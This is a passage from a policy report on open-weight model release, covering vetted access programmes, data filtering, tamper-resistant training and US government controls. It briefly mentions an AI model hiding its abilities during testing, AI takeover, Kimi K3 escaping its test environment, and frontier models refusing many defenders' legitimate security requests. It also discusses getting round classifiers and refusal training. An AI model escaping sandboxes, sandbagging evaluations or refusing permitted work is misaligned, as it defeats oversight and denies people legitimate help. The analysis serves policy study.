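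Users can also lose access to a hosted model through no fault of their own. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A security team that relied on them would have suddenly lost access.

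### The industry letter

On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of companies published an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Axios reported that the release of Kimi K3 had prompted the letter. The launch version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI had signed by 27 July. Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft's later list, which had more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August, also includes Amazon and SpaceX.

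The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, that they increase competition, and that they free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but held that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably strong models. They also wanted policymakers to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, give researchers more access to computing, and avoid "premature restrictions".

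They asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is nearly the reverse of the burden of proof that Özcan and colleagues propose. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when early cases are small and the remedy still works afterwards, as it might with some kinds of fraud. It is a poor rule for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the weights would be on thousands of machines by the time anyone had demonstrated the harm.

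Most of the signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run open models, and that Replit, which builds its product on other companies' models, gains from cheaper ones. OpenAI's signature may look more surprising because it mostly sells access to closed models, but Forlini suggests that it feared a government that could dictate which models companies may offer. She doesn't dismiss the companies' concerns as insincere, but the number of signatures is better evidence of their interests than of the danger of misuse.

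The research on chance gives some support to the letter's claim that outsiders find flaws and develop safeguards if they can examine a model. Gan and Isola could run their search, and Dufour and colleagues could check the results, because the models' weights were public. Ordinary customers of a closed model could not have done either. However, this research used models with at most 32 billion weights, so it is a better argument for publishing small models than the most capable ones.

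The signatories also compared open weights with open-source software, where many people can find and repair mistakes. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a programmer can read source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Software users also want the corrected version, while someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the old file if a new one has better safeguards. The letter cites no study of how often outside work on open weights has made models safer.

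### Concentration of power

Restrictions on release could leave the most capable models under the control of a few companies. The signatories warned that this would weaken competition and create single points of failure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, was more worried about government. In an article on open models, it argued that people who can run their own models are less exposed to official interference with their access to information and services. Cato wrongly blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face in the same article, but this argument doesn't depend on that claim. Alexander compares people who own their AI to free yeomen, and those who may use it only on a company's terms to serfs.

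David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, made a harsher accusation. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that the leading closed developers were already a duopoly by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. This claim about their motives fits poorly with the public record. OpenAI signed the letter a few days later, and Anthropic says it has never called for a ban.

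The worry about power is more serious for a model that nobody else can match, because one company alone has the capability for as long as it keeps the file. Even an honest company could get new owners, or a government could force it to cooperate. Someone who fears powerful institutions more than criminals might therefore prefer publication, even if it led to more crime.

Publication would reduce that imbalance but not remove it. A state with a large data centre could run 10,000 copies of a published model while a small business ran one. The public would still depend on whoever trains the next model, and developers can stop publishing. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy gives it grounds to withhold its strongest models.

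Supporters of restriction can limit the effect on competition by exempting weaker models, as Amodei proposes for those from universities and start-ups. Most businesses don't need the most capable model and could still use open-weight models for ordinary work. But only a few companies and governments would have the models that give their owners the most power, so an exemption may do little to answer the political objection.

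### Limits in one country

If the United States limited what American developers could publish, users could turn to models from elsewhere, as many already have. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That share leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines. The figures come from a report by congressional Republicans and the House committee on China, which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb told the investigators that it also valued being able to alter an open-weight model.

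Uren thinks the bigger risk is that American developers can't compete with cheap models that are good enough. He therefore favours the report's recommendation that the United States support its own open-weight models. He found the report vaguer about the security risks of using Chinese ones.

Attackers can use a public model from any country, so an American ban on open-weight releases would do little to prevent misuse if comparable Chinese models stayed public. Suppose the best American open-weight model could break into 30 of 100 test systems and the best Chinese one into 28. The ban would reduce the number of systems attackers could break into by only two, or by none if the Chinese model were the stronger. The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that regulation would have to be global to work, which he considers close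 to impossible, and that governments should concentrate on defence.

This objection assumes that foreign developers have a similar model, so it is much weaker for an unreproducible one. If the American model broke into 80 systems and nobody else's broke into more than 28, one country acting alone could keep a large capability from becoming public. It would still have to stop the model's weights from leaking, and the advantage would end once a foreign developer caught up and published. National limits are least useful for ordinary open-weight models, the ones most people argue about, but could be useful for a rare, exceptional model.

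### Greenblatt's argument

Most of the arguments so far are that open weights do less harm than people fear, or that restrictions wouldn't prevent the harm. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt grants that open-weight models could cause many deaths if they can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, but he doubts that people worried about larger risks should oppose their release. He made this argument in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

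Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had the capability. Most of the deaths would come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. He thought open weights would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He called the estimate quite uncertain.

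He valued each life at between $1 million and $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights would be that large. Considered on its own, release at this level would therefore do more harm than good.

His conclusion changed because far more powerful AI systems could later take control from humans. He put the chance of this at roughly 30%, and thought that, on average, perhaps 20% of all people would die from AI takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce this danger because researchers outside the companies could study a model's internal workings and retrain it as they liked. They would also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He judged these benefits probably outweighed the deaths from misuse, but didn't calculate them.

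A rough calculation shows how this conclusion could be right. With eight billion people, a 20% average death toll is 1.6 billion. Open weights would offset 100,000 deaths if each year of release cut that toll by one part in 16,000. If each year of release instead raised the toll by the same amount, it would cause another 100,000 deaths. Nobody can measure effects that small. Greenblatt also acknowledges that open weights could help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably harmful. His argument therefore depends on a judgement about whether open weights slightly lower or slightly raise a very large risk.

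Readers challenged that judgement in the comments. One had seen hardly any safety research using the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models, and thought researchers mostly used much smaller ones. If so, publishing small models would bring most of the research benefit with less danger. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use somewhat larger models over time. Another commenter worried that countries such as North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model, could fine-tune a published one. A third suggested that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing and then spread out of control once its developer published it.

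The estimate of deaths may also be too high for the models of that time, given the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, but that trial was too small to be conclusive.

Greenblatt did not conclude that developers should publish such models. He said he would not campaign for release, because the deaths would be a serious harm and the benefit was uncertain. But he thought people mainly concerned about AI takeover should not campaign against it either, partly because a fight with the supporters of open weights would be politically damaging. He still wanted companies to test their models properly and keep their existing safety promises.

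His view would change if models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, spread and maintain themselves without human help, or greatly accelerate research on biological weapons. He would also see much less reason to accept the deaths if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Some of these conditions may be closer to being met now than when he wrote. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, mentions that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own AI tool, though this doesn't show how much faster its research has become.

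His argument gives little support for publishing an unreproducible model in particular. Most safety research needs access to some capable models, but ordinary ones are enough. An unreproducible model would add something only if researchers could learn from whatever made it unusual.

### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander is neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He predicts that open weights will probably not last, but he would rather wait for events to settle the question than spend political effort on a ban now. He argues that societies dislike preparing for disasters and react very strongly after one, so pushing for early action makes sense only when acting after the first serious incident would be too late.

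He thinks AI takeover is a danger of that kind, because a highly intelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't think criminal hacking is one. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, but governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. If defenders proved able to cope, society would have kept the benefits of open weights.

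Biological attacks worry him more, but he notes that the median number of deaths is zero in a list of known attacks by people not acting for a state. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so he thinks a small attack would alarm governments in time. He concedes that attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no attempt between those two points.

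His position assumes that a ban would still work after the first disaster. A ban would stop new releases, but attackers could keep using the model involved in that disaster. This would matter most in biology, where old models stay dangerous.

An unreproducible model would also weaken Alexander's case for waiting. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give society time to study a dangerous capability before everyone had it. But a secret variant of a public model could have a capability that no closed developer had seen. If that variant were far better than other models, the first attack using it might not be small.

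## Staged release, vetted access and safeguards built into weights

A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model to itself. It can publish weaker versions first, let selected people use the model on the company's machines, or try to make weights that are fairly safe even if a malicious actor downloads them. These measures do little about a group that already has a secret model, apart from giving its targets better tools. But they could prevent such a group from getting someone else's exceptional model or making one from a released model.

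### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table adds what the developer can still see and do at each level.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What it can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | All use, because only staff have the model | Everything |
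| Gradual or staged | More at each stage | Depends on whether it shares weights or a service | Whatever it has not yet published |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's website | Requests and answers | Safeguards, accounts and the model itself |
| Cloud or programming interface | Use from within the customer's own software | Requests and answers, but often not who the final user is | Safeguards, accounts and the model itself |
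| Downloadable | The weights | Almost nothing | Only future versions |
| Fully open | The weights, data and code | Almost nothing | Only future versions |

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) recommended letting outsiders use an AI system without letting them download its weights. Under structured access, the developer has to restrict what users can do with the system and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying it or taking it apart. Shevlane argued that this works best through a cloud service, because users have much more opportunity to tamper with software on their own machines.

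Structured access would have stopped the group in the opening case from searching for a better variant, because the group could not have added random numbers to weights it didn't have. If the developer offered fine-tuning as a service, the group could have tried that instead, but the altered model would have stayed on the developer's machines.

Distillation is harder to prevent. If a company sells access to a model that nobody else knows how to make, rivals may be able to copy some of the model's abilities without repeating the process that made it. This was still a concern in November 2026, when Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) mentioned defences against distillation in its report on Anthropic's latest release.

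Staged access can fail earlier if developers first share the weights with a small group. Solaiman records that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, leaked while its developer was releasing it gradually.

### GPT-2 in four stages

The best-known example of staged release is OpenAI's GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model, which could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It published versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

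OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email, or automate abusive posts on social media. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as a way to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare against misuse, and let society get used to such models.

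Before publishing the two largest versions of GPT-2, OpenAI looked for misuse of the earlier ones and found minimal evidence. It also cited what it had learned from its research partners and from the model's beneficial uses. This doesn't show that delaying their release prevented misuse, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that some researchers considered the delay a wise precaution while others dismissed it.

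Other people could build similar models while OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2. The two students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 before OpenAI published that version, and the University of Washington team had already built Grover. OpenAI could still delay the release of its own weights, but it could no longer decide when the public would have a similar model, so the delay gained only months.

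The developer of an unreproducible model would have more control over when to release it, but might have no weaker version to release first. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, so the public could study a weak version before a strong one appeared. A model whose skill came from luck has no smaller versions with a weaker form of that skill. The small firm with the pump-controller model, for example, could admit users in stages, but it would have to train a weaker model specially before it could publish one.

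Staged release of weights also normally ends with publishing the full model, which malicious actors can then download and start trying to improve. It therefore delays misuse but doesn't prevent it, and helps most if defenders use the extra time.

### Claude Mythos: from chosen partners to applicants

Seven years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave defenders early access through Project Glasswing. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* asked whether this began an era of restricted AI. Helen Toner expected it to be the first of a series, and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute also thought other companies would do something similar. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Mythos seemed to be a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities. But Nature noted that researchers without access found it hard to judge whether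 all of Anthropic's fears were well founded.

Anthropic chose its first partners, about 50 in April 2026, who received up to $100 million in credits to use the model. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these partners' software could be catastrophic, and estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

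Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it was working to make Mythos-level abilities generally available, but that no developer it knew of had yet built good enough safeguards. By 12 June, when the US government's order interrupted access, Anthropic had a public model of this class, Fable 5. It may have been close to finishing the safeguards on 2 June, or have later decided that a lower standard was enough.

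The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Fable has classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, which block penetration testing (practice attacks on a system), exploit writing, and most biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and says the safeguards are just as robust.

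This arrangement lets the public use most of the model's abilities, but only the classifiers block the rest. Someone who can reliably get past them does not need to pass the vetting for Mythos, because the public model has the same abilities.

In October, Anthropic widened access for security teams with *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which offers three levels that teams can apply for according to the work they do. The November release also lets enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, even if they haven't joined the programme. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access for verified government security teams through a version of Amazon's cloud for the US public sector.

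The price also fell. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8.

Access widened in about six months from a list of chosen partners to a three-level programme that any qualified security team could apply to join. Anthropic had expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, so the first partners' head start probably lasted about as long as a secret lead of the same size would have.

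### OpenAI's cyber models and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI planned to admit more people from the start. It began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme would grow to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. The model can analyse a compiled program without its source code, which helps defenders find out what suspicious software does.

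OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to users in the highest tiers, beginning with vetted security companies, other organisations and researchers. It warned that these users might not be able to have their data deleted immediately, because it wanted to see how they used the model.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three access tiers handle a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. The version for verified defenders writes the demonstration but refuses to try it on a live system, while GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that too. Safeguards for verified defenders still block requests such as stealing passwords or deploying malware.

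OpenAI did not intend the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The vetting mainly determined what the model would agree to do. In August OpenAI reorganised its tiers under the name Daybreak. It recommends Daybreak Blue, which provides general models with looser safeguards, to most defenders. Daybreak Red provides models trained specially for cybersecurity, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models had been refusing requests from many defenders, a problem the new tiers were partly meant to address.

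OpenAI separated the release of GPT-6 Astra from the release of its most dangerous functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by customers of Daybreak Blue.

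OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the Daybreak version let approved customers do common defensive tasks, but only certain partners could use the most advanced functions.

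In November, OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers a version of Astra called GPT-6 Cyber and planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over several weeks. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, by default, requests from customers' own software must come from approved networks.

The public version of Astra depends on safeguards that are good but imperfect. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards may stop a request that the model accepts. OpenAI also looks for repeated misuse, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained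 Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users it considers high-risk.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. In April 2026 it offered access only to qualified business customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), organisations had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper oversight, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI's *Request access* adds that applicants had to show a government identity document and name someone responsible for safety.

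OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. It has since divided access into two tiers, described in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology and requires further approval. Only a limited set of organisations in that tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate plan.

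These criteria would exclude most lone attackers, but they are less effective against a trusted employee, so OpenAI also asks for controls on insider misuse. An admitted user with bad intentions could still learn something dangerous before anyone noticed. OpenAI could close the account but couldn't take back the knowledge, just as Anthropic couldn't take back a list of software flaws from a former Mythos user.

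Vetted access makes it harder to misuse a model that others can't reproduce, and it prevents users from modifying its weights to make a new model. It doesn't stop anyone from stealing the weights from the company or from improving a different model that is already public.

A small developer may be unable to set up programmes like these. Anthropic and OpenAI already had cloud services, identity checks and staff to investigate misuse. A student who found an exceptional variant of a public model would probably have to hand it to a larger organisation to make it available in this way.

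### Who gets left out, and who decides

Vetted programmes leave out many of the people who need protection. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the roughly 200 Glasswing partners at that time would have been one in a thousand.

Giving a few organisations early access can still help the rest through patches, although Just Security notes that users have long taken weeks or months to install them. Anthropic also thought the bottleneck was checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. If so, giving thousands more organisations a tool for finding flaws would help less than giving those that already have access more staff to fix them.

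Cost is another obstacle for small defenders. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI is supporting a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services with limited resources. But a subsidy doesn't help organisations that fail the vetting or haven't heard of the programme.

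The companies also decide who qualifies, although they have a commercial interest in who does. OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it hoped to use objective criteria and automate more of the checks. But for now it still decides, at least for the more sensitive functions, since it reviews applications and tells applicants that approval is not automatic.

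*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose early users. One reason was that auditors might keep quiet about a model's faults if the developer could end their access. A board could also consider groups that a company has no commercial reason to serve. The board would need to understand security well enough to tell real defenders from convincing impostors, which is hard for companies too.

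The same objection applies when a government decides who gets access. When American officials allowed more than 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again in June, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression complained that nobody knew how they had been chosen. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who disliked the idea of a government picking a company's customers. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address more of this criticism than changing who decides.

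Admitting more defenders also gives criminals more accounts to steal. Suppose they take over one approved account in 1,000 each year. A programme with 200 accounts would average one theft every five years, while one with 100,000 would average 100 a year. Even a small programme can fail, as happened when people got into Mythos Preview through a contractor.

The companies have responded with stronger logins and more monitoring. Since June, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to use an account-security setting that resists phishing (fake messages or websites that steal passwords). By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some defenders can't accept that, because their requests contain secrets about their own weaknesses. Anthropic plans to let the monitoring software run on data in the customer's own storage, which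 would reduce the problem.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Light fine-tuning can undo refusal training because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Removing the relevant text from the training data is more durable, since the model never learns that knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this for biological threats. They filtered documents on dangerous topics out of the training text in several stages, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

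The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of this text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the existing methods they tested.

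That is a large improvement, though the attack wouldn't have taken much computing. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so 300 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^19 calculations. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 calculations a second could finish in less than nine hours. The protection comes mainly from how hard it is to find the right text and teach it to the model. A state with its own weapons researchers might have much better material than O'Brien and colleagues used.

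Filtering also fails if the model can look up the missing information. When the researchers supplied that information in a prompt, the filtered models could use it. Someone who runs a model at home can connect it to a search engine or a private collection of papers. According to its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered dangerous biological material from the training data. Yet the version that Wallace and colleagues trained to search the web scored about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. They had also fine-tuned that version, so the result doesn't show how much searching contributed.

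Filtering may be particularly useful against derivation by luck. If random changes mostly bring out abilities a model already has, they are very unlikely to supply the correct details of a laboratory procedure it never learned. This is only an inference, because the random-search experiments used ordinary models such as Qwen2.5. The argument is also stronger for factual knowledge than for general reasoning, which a filtered model keeps.

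The method is much less promising for intrusion. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity directly to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. A developer could leave hacking manuals out of the training data, but removing the underlying skill might mean leaving out so much code that the model became a poor programmer, which few customers would want.

Filtering the training text also comes too late for a model already found by luck. The developer would have to train a new model from scratch on the filtered text, and it might not have the unusual skill. Filtering therefore makes more sense for the ordinary public models that others build on.

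### Making weights hard to retrain

Training for tamper resistance starts from a model that may already have dangerous abilities and tries to make them hard to recover. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training. The program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much dangerous ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack will achieve less. The training tries to minimise

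L(θ) + λ · H(A(θ))

Here L(θ) is the model's error on ordinary tasks, A(θ) is the model after the simulated attack, and H measures the attacked model's dangerous ability. λ determines how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for safety. Suppose one set of weights has an ordinary error of 2.0 and a dangerous ability of 0.8 after an attack, while another has 2.1 and 0.3. If λ is 1, the totals are 2.8 and 2.4, so the training favours the second set despite its slightly worse ordinary performance.

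This approach depends on the developer correctly guessing what the attacker will do. A model that resists one kind of fine-tuning may fail against different data, larger adjustments or a longer attack. Random search may not resemble any attack the developer simulated. The attacker can also keep trying in private until an attempt succeeds.

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, covering training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring models after release. Some of these problems make others harder to solve. A developer can't tell how well a safeguard resists tampering without testing it against strong attacks. After releasing the model, the developer may never learn that an attack worked, because nobody has to report a private modification.

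A developer could still combine these methods with vetted access by publishing a filtered version for general use and offering the full version only to vetted researchers through its own service. DeepSeek's December policy would allow something similar, since the company can publish a substitute when the original model is too dangerous. In biology, such a substitute could deny small groups a good starting point while remaining useful to most legitimate users, though a state with enough data and computing power could probably retrain it. In cybersecurity, the substitute would have to be worse at programming to be much safer.

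## Laws and government controls on release

A company's release policy binds only that company, which can change it at any time. Governments could set common rules, but as of December 2026 no federal law in the United States forbids developers from publishing the weights of a capable model. Most American controls apply to closed models or to chips.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a US government study of possible limits on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions but did not rule them out. It advised the government to monitor what open-weight models could do, compare the evidence with warning signs chosen in advance, and act if the danger grew. The government has since set up a system for examining new models, but so far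 it covers only closed ones.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order directed several agencies to devise a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

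Some news reports made the order sound stricter than it is. According to *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP story in The Standard, the order called for major developers to submit new models for review 30 days before public release. Under the order, developers take part voluntarily, and the period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the first outside partners get the model.

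Only a model's cybersecurity capability triggers the order. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computer systems. Because the test is classified, developers may not know exactly where the threshold is. Secrecy also has an advantage, since a developer that knew the test could tune a model to score just below the threshold.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing any model. Just Security argues that the president could lawfully have created such a licence only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress. A licence requirement for publishing weights might also face a free-speech challenge, because American courts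 have treated some computer source code as protected expression. It is unsettled whether that protection extends to model weights, which are files of numbers that people cannot read.

A criminal group with a secret model would not volunteer for this review, but other parts of the order do more about that danger. They create a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and they direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. The attorney general must also prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures could help whether the attacker has a public model, a stolen one or a variant produced by chance.

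### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to demand a licence, which led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said it had limited the launch at the government's request, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

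In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He reasons that because the government punished one developer, others will now treat its requests as orders. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He mainly objects that officials act under secret rules, without explicit authority from Congress, and could favour a friendly company or political party without anyone knowing.

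OpenAI's statement supports the claim that government approval affected the timing of a release. But one order and one request are a small sample, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Conner's organisation is also a progressive critic of the administration. He still wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, possibly including open-weight ones, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

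Neither episode involved published weights, and the suspension was temporary. The Commerce Department's demand worked because Anthropic ran the models on a service it could switch off. If Anthropic had already published Fable 5's weights, the demand would not have disabled downloaded copies.

### The August framework and open weights

The administration presented its review framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so what the public knows about it comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them once released.

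Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same meeting said they might extend the framework to open-weight models later. Both reports can be true, since the exemption could be temporary. Some of the other confusion comes from mixing up the June order, which covers models based on cyber capability alone, with the August framework, which reportedly narrows this to closed models.

The exemption applies to American and foreign open-weight models alike. Even without it, the framework could not in practice reach Chinese developers, because it depends on companies that want good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The administration had not settled the separate question of whether to restrict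 the use of Chinese models.

An American developer might still be unsure whether the review applies to an open-weight model before its release. Until then, only the developer has the model file, as with a closed model. If officials go by the developer's plans, a company could avoid the review by intending to publish. The promise not to restrict open models covers them "once they've been released", so it gives developers less reassurance about the weeks before.

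The framework could reduce the risk of theft. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before the government saw it, and would never have to submit one it didn't plan to release.

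The definitions are also unclear to developers. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear meaning. In September, a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were making a new frontier model. Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still not public and that it remained unclear which models it covered.

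Critics disagree about whom the exemption helps. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could help Chinese companies. The exemption spares open-weight developers a review, but Fortune reports that smaller and open-source developers worried customers might come to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should also cover open-weight models. It concedes that some of the most disturbing incidents involved closed models, but cites security researchers who said Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment. That incident did not involve a break-in at another organisation. A better reason to include open-weight models is that testing before publication is the government's last chance to influence what everyone can download.

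### Export controls on weights

Export controls might help keep a dangerous model from foreign attackers. The US government wrote one specifically for model weights but never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models.

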